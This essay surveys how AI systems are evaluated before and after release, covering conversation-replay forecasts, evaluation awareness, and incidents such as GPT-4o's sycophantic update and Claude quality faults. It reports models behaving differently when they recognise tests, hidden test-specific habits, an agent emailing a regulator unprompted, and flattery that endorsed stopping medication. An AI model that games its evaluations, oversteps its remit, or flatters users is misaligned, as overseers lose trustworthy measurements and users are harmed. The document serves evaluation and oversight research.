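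The study's worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was of the same behaviour. The simulation predicted a rate of 1.7 per 100,000, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. A forecast that assumed no change from GPT-5.2 would have been off by a factor of only three.

To find the cause, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4. The rates should have matched if the simulated product behaved like the real one, but for several categories they didn't. The largest errors therefore came mostly from the test environment, and much less from changes in what people asked. The team suspects that the main cause was its software for generating replies, which differed from the software behind ChatGPT, and says it has since dealt with this. It estimates that a perfect environment would have left no error larger than about 2.5 times. That would be a great improvement, but the estimate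 is calculated from the old data and has not yet been confirmed by a new forecast.

### What Challenging Prompts can and can't stand for

People at OpenAI took the Challenging Prompts from real conversations in which a model had misbehaved, which is close to what Husain and Shankar recommend. The 12-to-7 result therefore comes from comparing real cases chosen for difficulty with real cases chosen at random, and the random ones better predicted what happened next. It doesn't show that real failures are better predictors than imagined ones.

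Scores on hard cases don't translate directly into failure rates, so Williams and colleagues fitted a line for each category through three earlier models' test scores and real failure rates, then used it to predict GPT-5.4's rate. Three points are too few to fit a line reliably. GPT-5.4 failed none of the test prompts about non-violent wrongdoing, so the line predicted 0.7 failures per 100,000, but the real figure was 11.4.

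The study contains one piece of evidence in favour of lists drawn up in advance. Over these releases, OpenAI knows of only one significant new kind of misaligned behaviour in ChatGPT that its existing list didn't cover. However, that list came from experience with similar models, so this offers little reassurance to a team launching its first product.

### Models that recognise a test

Tests can also mislead when a model can detect that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. If the model behaves better when it detects a test, its score will overstate how well it behaves with customers, and adding more tests of the same sort won't correct this.

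Williams and colleagues used three methods to measure whether GPT-5.2 recognised tests. They showed a separate copy of the model a complete transcript and asked whether it came from real use or a test. They searched the model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, for remarks that someone was testing its alignment. They also looked for "metagaming", which is any reasoning about how the model is being graded or overseen.

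| Source of the transcripts | Labelled a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench (coding problems) | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 99.9% | 0% | 1.5% |

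All six standard evaluations or groups of evaluations in the study fell between 98.9% and 100% on the first measure. The simulated conversations were nearly indistinguishable from real ones, as expected, since everything except the last reply was real. The false alarms are also understandable, because many of the real conversations that the model mistook for tests involved people trying out its abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

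The near-perfect detection rates don't show that the model treated the tasks as tests while it worked. The detector relied mostly on obvious signs of format, such as exam-style questions or an instruction to produce a file called "solution.py". GPT-5.2 could identify the mathematics problems as a test when asked, but it almost never reasoned about graders while solving them. Nearly all of the 26.8% figure comes from a single evaluation about sabotaging a safety test, where the model mentioned alignment testing in 44% of runs, while it never mentioned it in several of the other scheming tests.

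*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) supports this reading for open models. The best detector scored 0.62, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, on prompts that separated benchmark format from test context. Some detectors that had looked capable on ordinary benchmarks dropped to chance.

Simulated conversations triggered slightly less awareness of being tested than real ones. In an online discussion of the study by Williams and colleagues, a reader asked what triggers this awareness, and a reply pointed to surprises such as a tool that returns an error or a file that someone has edited since the model last read it. These surprises also happen in real use. A shop can't make its tests convincing just by removing them, because a test in which every tool works may look less real to the model than one in which the payment system is down.

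### Whether awareness changes behaviour

A test is still useful if the model recognises it but behaves as it would in use. Researchers have studied whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour, and their results vary by model and method.

In one method, called steering, researchers find a pattern in the model's internal activity that goes with being tested, then strengthen or weaken it while the model answers. *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?* applied this to open reasoning models and found a significant effect on safety behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) notes that the effect varied between models in direction as well as size, so recognising a test does not always make a model behave better. Anthropic steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a similar way, according to a speaker in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*. When Anthropic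 suppressed patterns linked to fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned tests much less and misbehaved more. This is good evidence that the ordinary test overstated how well the model behaves, but not proof, because altering a model's internal activity can have other effects too.

Another method makes the test more convincing without changing the model being tested. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, used Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents a scenario and plays the user and the software while the tested model responds. They had the first model draft four versions of each step, improve them using the tested model's criticism, and continue with the version that seemed most like real use.

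They then showed the tested models pairs of transcripts, one from an audit and one from real use, and asked which was more realistic. Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the audit 10% of the time before the change and 26% afterwards. For GPT-5.5, the rate rose from 1% to 6%. If the audits were indistinguishable from real use, the models would pick them 50% of the time, so invented scenarios remain easy to spot even after considerable effort to make them realistic.

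Three of the four models showed more worrying behaviour in the more realistic audits, and GPT-5.5 showed less. Other changes to the scenarios could explain this even if the three models had not been gaming the original audits. The requests had become subtler and more gradual, and the model could usually consult a person. GPT-5.5's worst results in the original scenarios came largely from drastic steps that nobody had asked for, such as emailing a regulator when it found evidence of wrongdoing and couldn't reach anyone, a situation that never arose in the realistic versions. Sonnet 4.6 was more willing to go along with harm when it was part of routine work than when it was announced at the outset. Ahlqvist and colleagues think that current models rarely game their tests, and their results give at least as much reason to distrust crude scenarios as to suspect the models of gaming them.

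Reading a model's reasoning is the simplest check for test awareness, and it catches some cases. Bharadwaj, on the AI Alignment Forum, describes work by the company Goodfire and the UK's AI Security Institute which found that newer open models more often mention that they are being tested, and that this inflates their measured safety. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) also write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that such awareness has already influenced alignment test results.

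If a model doesn't mention being tested, that is weak evidence that it hasn't recognised the test. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, examined six open models and found that each one's internal activity differed between test prompts and real chats. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers gave no hint of this, and the prompts that produced the most test-like activity were hardly more likely to draw a comment about testing. The researchers don't claim that the difference affected the models' behaviour.

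Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, show that a model could behave differently in tests without mentioning testing in its reasoning. They used models that had been deliberately trained into a harmless habit of adding type hints (optional labels in computer code) more often when the setting looked like a test. They then resampled the models' reasoning until no mention of testing remained. One model still used type hints 7 percentage points more often in tests, and a smaller one 65 points more often. Because the habit was trained in on purpose, the experiment doesn't measure how common such hidden habits are, but it does show that monitoring the reasoning can miss them entirely.

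Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on a leading model's alignment because the model so often remarked on being tested that the results were unreliable. UK AISI checked whether four leading models would sabotage safety research and found no confirmed case. But two of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5, could tell the tests from real use when asked, which makes the result somewhat less reassuring.

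For most of what an online shop tests, it doesn't matter much whether the agent notices that it is being tested. There is little reason to expect that noticing a test would make it apply the return window to sale items more accurately. Awareness is a serious problem for tests of deception, sabotage or obedience to limits, because these tests are supposed to rule out an agent that behaves well only when it is observed.

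### Agents and their tools

An agent's next step depends on what its tools return, so a replay has to supply those results. As in shadow running, the unreleased model can't safely use the real tools. It is often impossible to rebuild the outside world as it was at the time of the conversation, because one coding session can involve hundreds of tool calls that read or change files.

Williams and colleagues had another language model make up the results. They tried this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI's own employees had used Codex. To help the simulating model, they gave it four things:

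- the original session, so that a repeated tool call could get the same result as before
- a copy of the code as it was at that moment, in which it could run commands
- a searchable collection of past tool calls and their results
- read-only access to network services

A separate model then tried to tell real continuations from simulated ones. It mistook the simulated version for the real one 11.6% of the time without the extra material and 49.5% of the time with all of it, which is close to chance. Replaying GPT-5.4's sessions through GPT-5.4 also produced rates of misbehaviour close to those in real use.

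This is encouraging and suggests that borrowing a real session works much better than inventing one. Ahlqvist and colleagues also placed their invented coding scenarios inside real coding software, so the instructions and tools matched an actual product's. Sonnet 4.6 then judged the audit more realistic than a real transcript 21% of the time, up from 9%, and GPT-5.5 only 3%. The two studies set different tasks, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is wide.

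One reason for caution is that the simulator and the model that judged realism were both based on GPT-5.4, so they may have shared blind spots. The original session also becomes less useful when the new model takes a different route from the old one, which is when a forecast would be most valuable. Even a realistic simulation does not guarantee a correct forecast. Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI used the method to forecast that the model would be more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in most categories. The study reports those forecasts but not the rates that followed, so the main test of the method on agents is still missing.

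The shop's support agent has only a few tools, so they are easier to simulate than those of a general coding agent. The shop could copy its order records each evening and let the new version work on the copy. A simulated refund would then depend on the right order, the right price and any earlier refund. The shop would still need records of past calls to simulate the payment company's behaviour, such as the unclear response that leads an agent to pay twice.

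### Replaying public conversations

Nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the main study, because the conversations are private. The researchers therefore tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations. Its creators gathered them in 2023 and 2024 by giving people free access to older ChatGPT models if they agreed to share their chats.

Sheahan and Carroll (2026) report in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that replaying 100,000 WildChat conversations through GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 gave forecasts that were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. The WildChat forecasts also identified the better of two models 63.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. These results are surprisingly good for conversations two or three years old. The replayed conversations also revealed calculator hacking in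 GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to that in real use.

The results were much worse for behaviour that involves tools or longer tasks. In Sheahan and Carroll's analysis, which added two older models, errors for the six categories most relevant to agents were about 37 times larger than for the other categories. WildChat contains little such work. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two messages from the user, and 3% consisted of a single greeting.

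Outsiders also usually can't read a model's full reasoning, which OpenAI's graders use to judge whether the model meant to deceive. Hiding the reasoning from the grader raised the average error on misaligned behaviours from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. The error grew most for concealed uncertainty, where it roughly tripled, because a confident answer looks the same whether or not the model had doubts.

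Sheahan and Carroll replayed 10,000 WildChat prompts through 15 models from four companies and asked GPT-5.4 to flag any misaligned reply. Eleven of the models also had published scores from Petri, which uses entirely invented scenarios. The two methods agreed on which model was better in 53 of 55 pairs.

The agreement between the WildChat and Petri results suggests that invented scenarios are more informative than their critics claim. Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations. WildChat may pick up a general tendency towards safe behaviour that also governs how models act when the stakes are high. Or Petri's overall score may mostly reflect everyday faults, such as inventing facts or agreeing too readily, despite its dramatic scenarios. They don't know which is right, and they had to infer some of the model names in the Petri results from release dates. On either explanation, invented scenarios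 seem good enough for deciding which of two models behaves better overall, but they don't show how many customers will run into a particular problem.

### New products, new abilities and rare failures

A team launching its first product has no past conversations to replay. The shop may be able to use old customer emails and chats with its human staff instead. Unlike synthetic queries, these contain real problems in customers' own words. WildChat's results suggest that imperfectly matched conversations can still be useful for predicting common failures. But people may write differently to a machine, and the shop would have no earlier forecasts from which to judge how far off its new ones might be.

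Adding a new ability to an established product causes a similar problem. If the shop starts letting its agent change delivery addresses, a replay of old conversations will contain few that test this ability, because customers rarely asked the old agent to do it or gave up when it refused. Williams and colleagues warn that their results come from a series of fairly similar models and don't show that the method would still work after a sudden jump in what a model can do.

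Conditions of use change even when a model gains no new ability. A single model's rates of misbehaviour often varied more from week to week than rates changed between one model and the next. Some of this variation came from OpenAI's own adjustments, such as edits to the model's standing instructions. A forecast for "GPT-5.4" is therefore a forecast for GPT-5.4 as OpenAI configured it, with the people who used it that month.

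Replaying conversations still misses very rare failures, though stratified sampling can help by replaying more of the conversations that seem likely to go wrong. OpenAI's LASER tool combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to find the conversations most worth evaluating. But these methods can only select conversations that have already happened, so the shop would still need testers to pose as the violent former partner.

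## How failures surface and get repaired after release

Husain and Shankar's advice assumes that a team will notice failures in use early enough to fix them at a tolerable cost. Software is quick to change, but first someone has to notice the failure, find its cause and decide to act. If a fault affects a share p of conversations, the number it spoils before the repair is:

p × conversations per day × days until the repair

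A fault that affects 0.8% of the online shop's 3,000 daily conversations spoils 24 a day. That comes to 120 if the shop repairs the fault in five days and 720 if the repair takes a month. Some repairs at leading AI companies have taken five days, and others have taken a month.

### The GPT-4o release of April 2025

Between May 2024 and early May 2025, OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness. The April 2025 update that made the model more flattering combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Developers use a reward signal to score a model's answers during training, so that the model learns to produce more of the answers that score well. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the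 main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

Before the release, OpenAI ran offline evals of the model's math, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness. Its safety evals focused on malicious users, with further tests on high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. It also had some evals for invented facts and deception, but used them more to track progress than to block a launch. Experienced staff then talked to the model at length, in what they called "vibe checks", and OpenAI gave it to a small number of users in an A/B test.

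Some expert testers had vague doubts about the update, including about its tone and style, but OpenAI released it because the evals and the A/B test favoured it.

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. It watched early usage and feedback for two days, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night the company edited the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation), which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it started returning users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI took about three days to recognise the problem and five to remove the update.

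Five days is fast, but about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) lists user reports that ChatGPT praised an absurd business idea, endorsed one person's decision to stop taking medication, and told another person that they were a messenger from God. We can't tell from these reports how often such replies occurred, but some of the damage could clearly outlast the update, since someone who stopped taking medication won't necessarily start again after a rollback.

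People who favour broad testing before launch can point out that OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and that OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged it. Yet no launch test measured sycophancy, although Georgetown Law notes that public test sets were available. Many such tests check whether a model changes its answer to fit the user's stated opinion, which isn't quite the same as praising a bad business plan, but OpenAI could have written a few dozen prompts of its own with very little effort.

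Husain and Shankar's side can reply that OpenAI already had a broad range of tests, and that within three days real users exposed what those tests had missed. Sycophancy was also only one of many behaviours the Model Spec discouraged. Testing for all of them would have taken much more work than testing for sycophancy alone, which looks like a small job now because everyone knows which behaviour went wrong.

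This defence is weaker than it sounds, because a trial with real users had missed the problem too. The public noticed the failure within days, so it was common enough for a small trial to catch. The trial missed it because OpenAI judged the A/B test on aggregate figures such as thumbs-up ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and usage. OpenAI had also trained the update partly on thumbs-up ratings, so the trial mostly confirmed that the model had learned to please users. OpenAI would probably have drawn the same wrong conclusion from a larger trial, with more confidence.

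Reading the conversations might have worked better. Someone who read 100 transcripts from the A/B test and noted whatever seemed wrong could well have written "agrees with everything". The testers' unease was a good reason to do this. OpenAI's later method of replaying old conversations might also have produced flattering replies, though somebody would still have had to recognise flattery as a fault.

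After the rollback, OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy evals to its launch process. It also promised to block launches over behaviour problems even when the A/B test looks good, and planned an early phase in which volunteers could try some models. In July 2025 Georgetown Law observed that outsiders couldn't check these promises, because OpenAI had published only summaries of its fixes. The rollback only removed what the April update had added. Chatbots had flattered their users before that update, and the Stanford researcher Sanmi Koyejo said a full solution would take substantial changes to how companies train models.

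### Six faults in Claude

Two accounts from Anthropic describe faults that were harder to find. The first, *A postmortem of three recent issues*, covers August and September 2025. On 5 August, Anthropic's systems began sending about 0.8% of requests for its Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer texts, which gave worse answers. A routine change on 29 August to how Anthropic spread requests among its servers increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour on 31 August. About 30% of people who used Claude Code had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some people got poor answers repeatedly while others noticed nothing.

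Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic couldn't distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August and deployed a fix on 4 September, 30 days after the fault began. The fix took another 12 days to reach all of Anthropic's own platforms.

By then there were two more faults. One, introduced on 25 August, occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious syntax errors into code. Anthropic rolled it back on 2 September. The other affected how a model chooses its next word, which it draws at random from a list of likely candidates. A flaw in the software that prepares Anthropic's code for Google's chips sometimes removed the most likely word from the list. A workaround from December 2024 had been hiding this flaw, but Anthropic removed it in late August because it believed it had fixed the underlying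 cause. The same prompt could then succeed once and fail the next time. Anthropic reversed the change for one model on 4 September. It did the same for a second model on 12 September, after noticing that users' complaints about that model fitted the pattern. Anthropic's public log of the incident, *Model output quality* (2025), ends on 17 September.

Anthropic had run benchmarks and released its changes to small groups first, but neither precaution gave a clear warning. The evals missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules slowed the search by limiting engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users hadn't reported. These rules protect customers, but they also make it harder to use Husain and Shankar's method, which depends on reading traces.

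Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three further faults, from spring 2026. On 4 March the company reduced Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium, because long periods of thought sometimes made the program look frozen. Its tests had correctly shown that answers would be slightly less intelligent and waits much shorter, but they couldn't show whether users cared more about quality or speed. Users soon complained. Anthropic tried making the setting easier to find, but most people kept the default, and the company reversed the change on 7 April.

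On 26 March, Anthropic released a change that was supposed to clear Claude's old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug cleared it again at every later turn, so Claude kept working without its reasons for choosing its approach. The change had passed human and automated reviews, several kinds of automated test, and trial use by staff. Two unrelated experiments made the bug hard to reproduce inside the company. Anthropic took more than a week to confirm the cause and fixed the bug on 10 April.

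The last fault came from an instruction added on 16 April that limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in most final answers. Several weeks of testing had shown no decline. While investigating the complaints, Anthropic ran a broader set of evals and removed lines of the instructions one at a time. One eval showed a 3% drop, and the company withdrew the limits on 20 April.

| Fault | When the company recognised it | Time from release to repair | Would an earlier test have caught it? |
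|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery in GPT-4o | After 3 days | About 5 days | Probably, with prompts that invite flattery |
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | Investigation began after about 3 weeks | 30 days to the first fix | Only a test that used the live routing |
| Foreign characters in answers | Within 8 days | 8 days | Probably, with a simple check in code |
| Likeliest word removed | Within 10 days for the first model | 9 to 18 days, depending on the model | Probably not, as it came and went |
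| Lower default reasoning effort | Users complained soon after release | 34 days | No, because the question was what users preferred |
| Reasoning lost after a break | Cause confirmed after more than a week | 15 days | Yes, if someone had thought to resume an old session |
| Word limits | Within 4 days | 4 days | Yes, with the broader set of evals |

The last column relies on hindsight. A test that resumes a session after an hour is easy to write once someone knows about the bug, but beforehand it was one of hundreds of equally plausible tests. The word limits are a more convincing case for testing before launch, because a general eval of coding quality caught the problem without anyone having to foresee it. A broad regression suite has the same advantage, and Anthropic now runs one for every change to Claude Code's system prompt.

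The misrouted requests support the opposite conclusion, since a test on a separate machine would never have passed through the faulty routing. Anthropic responded by planning to run its quality evals continuously on the systems that serve customers. The shop could similarly send its live agent a few test questions every hour, using a dummy account for any refunds. This catches faults in the live system without waiting for a customer to complain, although it covers only the questions someone chose.

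In most of these cases, fixing the software took much less time than finding the fault. Anthropic's faults overlapped and affected different users at different times, so the complaints seemed to have no single cause. The shop can make its faults easier to trace by releasing one change at a time and recording the date of each.

All seven faults were discovered, and customers had noticed most of them. A fault that nobody notices gets no post-mortem, so these repair times may be much shorter than the time a typical failure lasts.

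### Surveys of failures that passed the tests

The technology news site VentureBeat has repeatedly asked firms about AI failures that got past their tests. *How to catch AI privacy violations in data pipelines and agent workflows* (Kota, 2026) reports that usually between 42% and 52% of firms test before release but had, in the previous 12 months, shipped an AI agent or feature that passed internal tests and later failed in use.

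The individual surveys vary more than this range suggests. In July 2026, VentureBeat's *The agent evaluation gap* (2026) found that 50% of 157 firms had had a customer-facing failure of this kind, and half of those had had more than one. In August, Plumb's *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (2026) put the figure at 61% of firms that test before release. In October, 42% of such firms reported failures that their tests had missed, but only about half of those failures had reached customers.

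The large drop in reported customer-facing failures between August and October more likely reflects differences in wording or in who answered than a real decline. VentureBeat's question normally covers the past 12 months, so the two surveys should have had ten months in common, and the true figure could hardly have fallen so far. Plumb notes that the July and August surveys drew on separate groups of readers and panel members who chose to take part. The August survey had only 140 respondents, and even a random sample of that size would have had a margin of error of about eight percentage points.

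The surveys also count firms rather than releases. If only one in 50 releases that pass a firm's tests later fails, a firm that makes 35 releases a year still has a 51% chance of at least one such failure. A result near 50% could therefore come from firms with excellent tests and frequent releases, or from firms with poor tests and few releases. VentureBeat's figures also leave out the failures that tests prevented, so they can't show whether the tests were worth the effort.

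In July, only about a quarter of firms ran real-time quality checks on live traffic, according to VentureBeat. Many of the others probably learn about bad answers from their customers. Firms may be growing more cautious. Plumb reports that among firms using autonomous agents, the share that expected to keep human approval for changes rose from 20% in July to 42% in August.

### What monitoring misses

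In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after booking, which the airline's policy didn't allow. A tribunal later held the airline liable. Software that only measures response times and error messages would have recorded a successful conversation. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) uses its title phrase for cases like this, in which a system is failing while every measurement in place looks normal. The paper also cites a system whose accuracy stayed between 86% and 88% over five checks while the variety of its answers fell by a factor of 6.5.

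Bajaj collected 50 incidents, of which 36 were publicly documented and 14 were composites that Bajaj built from anonymised patterns at companies. Bajaj classed 19 of the 36 public incidents (53%) as silent, meaning that no alert fired and people found out through an audit, a manual review or a complaint. All four public infrastructure failures, such as servers running out of memory, set off alerts or came to light within days, and the median time to detection was two hours. Failures of the evaluation process itself took a median of 30 days to detect.

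The 53% is a rough figure. All five public failures of evaluation count as silent by the paper's definition, and without them the share is 14 of 31, or 45%. Bajaj alone judged which incidents were silent. A second engineer sorted 20 of them by type and agreed with Bajaj on every one, but didn't check whether they were silent. The cases also came largely from court records, regulators and the press, where severe failures are over-represented. A fault that triggers an alert and disappears in ten minutes rarely leads to a lawsuit. One source is the inquiry into the British Post Office's Horizon, an accounting system from 1999 that is hardly comparable to a language model.

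Silent failures can still be detectable. Bajaj judges that checks nobody had installed could have caught most failures in three of the six types. Bajaj also classes failures found by manual review as silent, even though Husain and Shankar recommend manual review. The study is therefore better evidence against relying on automatic alerts than against learning from use. The shop's alerts would report a broken payment connection within minutes but miss an agent that politely applied the wrong return window.

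In their NIST report, Rao and colleagues list obstacles to better monitoring. They held three workshops in 2025, which drew about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies, and reviewed 87 papers. They found broad agreement that monitoring is necessary but no settled methods or shared vocabulary for it. Several of the obstacles would affect the shop:

- Companies share too little about their data, the components of their models and their incidents, so the shop may not know that its supplier has changed the model.
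- Records are hard to assemble when a system runs in several places. One refund might leave traces with the shop, the model's supplier and the payment company.
- Behaviour can drift gradually, with no single day on which it clearly breaks.
- People adapt to the system and the system's behaviour shifts in response, as might happen if customers learned which complaints produce vouchers.
- Staff with the right skills are hard to hire, and systems can grow faster than the means of watching them.

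The experts also left open how often to monitor, how much of the work to automate, and how to let users report problems without burdening them. The NIST report collects practitioners' views, so it can show that these obstacles are familiar, but not how many days each one adds to a repair.

People can disagree about whether a system is failing even when they have good records. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) describes the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that American courts used to estimate whether defendants would reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found racial disparities in how often the tool wrongly labelled people as high risk. The developer replied that a given score meant the same risk for each group. Both sides analysed the same data but defined fairness differently. The shop would have a similar argument over late returns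 if it had never decided when the 30 days begin.

Vadlamani and colleagues point out that repairs to a live system have to be quick, which rules out retraining the whole model. That leaves measures such as rolling back to an earlier version, editing the instructions or blocking certain actions. OpenAI both edited GPT-4o's instructions and rolled the model back. Editing instructions can cause new faults, however, as Anthropic's word limits did.

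### Evidence from drugs and medical devices

Medicine has longer records of failures after release than AI does. Drug companies have to test a new drug in people before the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it, but some safety problems emerge later. Downing and colleagues (2017), in *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics Approved by the US Food and Drug Administration Between 2001 and 2010*, followed 222 new drugs and biological treatments for a median of 11.7 years. After approval, they counted safety withdrawals, new boxed warnings (the FDA's most serious label warning), and public FDA safety communications.

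Of the 222 products, 71 (32%) had at least one such event. The 123 events were 3 withdrawals, 61 boxed warnings and 59 safety communications. The median time from approval to the first event was 4.2 years.

The size and length of drug trials explain part of this. The main trials behind an approval often include fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less. A side effect that affects one patient in 5,000 has only an 18% chance of appearing among 1,000 patients, and a six-month trial can't reveal harm that takes two years to develop. Even when a rare side effect such as a heart attack does appear, doctors may reasonably attribute a single case to something other than the drug.

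Most of the events added a warning to a drug that stayed on sale, and only 3 of the 222 products left the market over safety, so the study doesn't show that trials fail a third of the time. It covers only approved drugs, so it can't count the dangerous ones that trials kept from patients. It also counts FDA actions, which depend partly on how closely the agency was watching. Events were about twice as common for drugs with accelerated approval, which the FDA can grant on early signs of benefit. Having less evidence before approval may have left more problems to discover later, but the FDA may also have watched those drugs more closely.

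AI medical devices often reach the market with much less testing than drugs. Most enter the American market through a route that requires the maker to show that the device is substantially equivalent to an existing one, usually without a new trial in patients. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), a research letter in JAMA Health Forum, examined 950 devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. Sixty of them, or 6%, had been recalled, with 182 recalls in total. The most common causes were errors in diagnosis or measurement, and about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. Many of the recalled devices had no clinical validation.

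This fits the view that weak testing before release leads to early failures, but the study can't prove it. Many of the devices were too new to have had a late recall, which raises the proportion of early ones. Publicly traded companies made about half of the devices but accounted for more than 90% of the recalls. They may have rushed their products to market, or their devices may have had more users to find the faults. A recall can also be a software correction, after which hospitals keep using the device.

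A software company has two advantages over a drug company. It can return every user to an earlier version within a day or so, whereas a drug company can't change a pill that someone has already swallowed. It may also have a record of every conversation, while drug regulators rely heavily on reports from doctors and patients. With good monitoring, a common software fault should therefore come to light in days instead of years. Neither advantage helps much with irreversible harm or harm that appears outside the conversation, as when someone quietly stops taking a medicine because a chatbot approved.

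Frequent changes to software also make evidence from its use harder to interpret. A drug usually stays the same after approval, so each year of use adds evidence about the same product. Anthropic made three separate changes to Claude Code within about six weeks in 2026, so complaints from a single month could describe several different versions.

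## How to divide evaluation effort over a system's life

A team can decide separately for each failure mode whether to test before launch or learn from use, by comparing the cost of a test with the loss it would probably suffer if it waited for the failure to appear. The answer differs between a long-winded reply and a leaked address, and the answer for either one can change when the product gains users or switches to a new model.

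### The expected-loss rule

A test before launch is worth its cost when:

q × d × L > cost of the test

Here q is the chance that the fault is present, d is the chance that the test catches it if it is, and L is the loss before the team would have found and fixed the fault in use. That loss is:

L = failure rate × conversations per day × days until the repair × harm per failure

The harm should include losses to customers and outsiders, since a company that counts only its own losses will underestimate the harm from a leaked address. The cost of the test should include any delay to the launch and staff time spent on false alarms.

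A test catches a fault only if its cases trigger the fault and the grader recognises it. The formula for finding a rare failure gives the chance that a given number of cases will trigger it. If that chance is 75% and an LLM judge recognises 80% of failures, then d, the chance that the test catches the fault, is 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6.

Wagner (2006), in *A Model and Sensitivity Analysis of the Quality Economics of Defect-Detection Techniques*, proposed a more detailed version of this rule for ordinary software. For each fault, Wagner multiplies the chance that it causes a failure in use, the chance that a test finds it, and the combined cost of repairing it later and the damage it does. If a team uses several tests, each gets credit only for the faults that earlier ones missed. If one check catches 90% of double refunds, the next can add at most the remaining 10%. A second check that also catches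 90% on its own would raise the total to 99% if the two missed faults independently, but would add nothing if both missed the same ones.

### Three failures of a support agent

The following figures for the online shop are invented, including the cost of each test:

| Failure | q | d | L | q × d × L | Cost of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wordy answers | 0.5 | 0.6 | 5% × 3,000 × 3 days × $0.50 = $225 | $67.50 | $2,000 |
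| Double refunds | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.5% × 3,000 × 14 days × $80 = $16,800 | $3,024 | $200 |
| Leaked customer records | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.001% × 3,000 × 90 days × $50,000 = $135,000 | $4,050 | $3,000 |

The test for wordy answers is a poor use of the budget, even though they are the most likely fault. Staff who read a few traces in the first days will notice the problem and shorten the answers by editing the agent's instructions. Even if the fault were certain to be present, a perfect test for it would save the shop only $225.

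The test costs $2,000 because it needs an LLM judge. An expert would take ten hours to label 150 examples at four minutes each, and an engineer might spend another 15 hours building and checking the judge, both at $80 an hour. hamel.dev recommends using 10–20% of the labeled examples to show the judge how to grade, and splitting the rest between improving the judge and a final check on examples not used to design it. The guide also expects such judges to need weekly maintenance, which would add to the cost.

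Double refunds are less likely but cost much more. In this example they are five times as common as in the earlier examples, so the agent makes 15 a day, or 210 in the two weeks before someone notices them in the accounts. A few lines of code can compare each refund with the items returned, so the test is worth about 15 times its cost.

The leak happens once in 100,000 conversations, or about once a month. It could easily go on for 90 days, because the customer whose record the agent gave away may never find out. In the test, people try to talk the agent into revealing other customers' records. They have only a 30% chance of finding the weakness, but the test is still marginally worth buying.

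The results also depend on the size of the business. A company with 300,000 conversations a day would lose 100 times as much as the shop to wordy answers in the same three days, and the $2,000 judge would be worth $6,750. This is one reason for a company like OpenAI to test before launch many minor behaviours that the shop can leave until later.

### What a staged rollout can replace

Suppose the shop first gives the agent to 5% of its customers for 14 days. The agent then has 2,100 conversations, and any fault does a twentieth of the harm it would do at full traffic over the same period.

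If the double-refund fault is present, the rollout should produce about ten double refunds and will almost certainly produce at least one. The fault would then cost the shop $840 instead of $16,800. With L reduced to $840, the test before launch is worth only $151, less than the $200 it costs, so the rollout can replace it.

But someone has to look for the double refunds before the shop widens the release. Staff who read 100 of the 2,100 conversations have only a 39% chance of seeing at least one. The code check would find all ten double refunds, so the shop should write it once and use it at both stages.

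The rollout can't replace the test for leaks. If the agent has that fault, there is only a 2% chance that it will show up in 2,100 conversations, so a clean rollout lowers the chance that the agent has the fault only from 10% to 9.8%. For a 95% chance of seeing a leak, the shop would need about 300,000 conversations, which would take five and a half years at 5% of traffic or 100 days at full traffic. Even then, the shop would discover the fault only after the agent had leaked someone's record.

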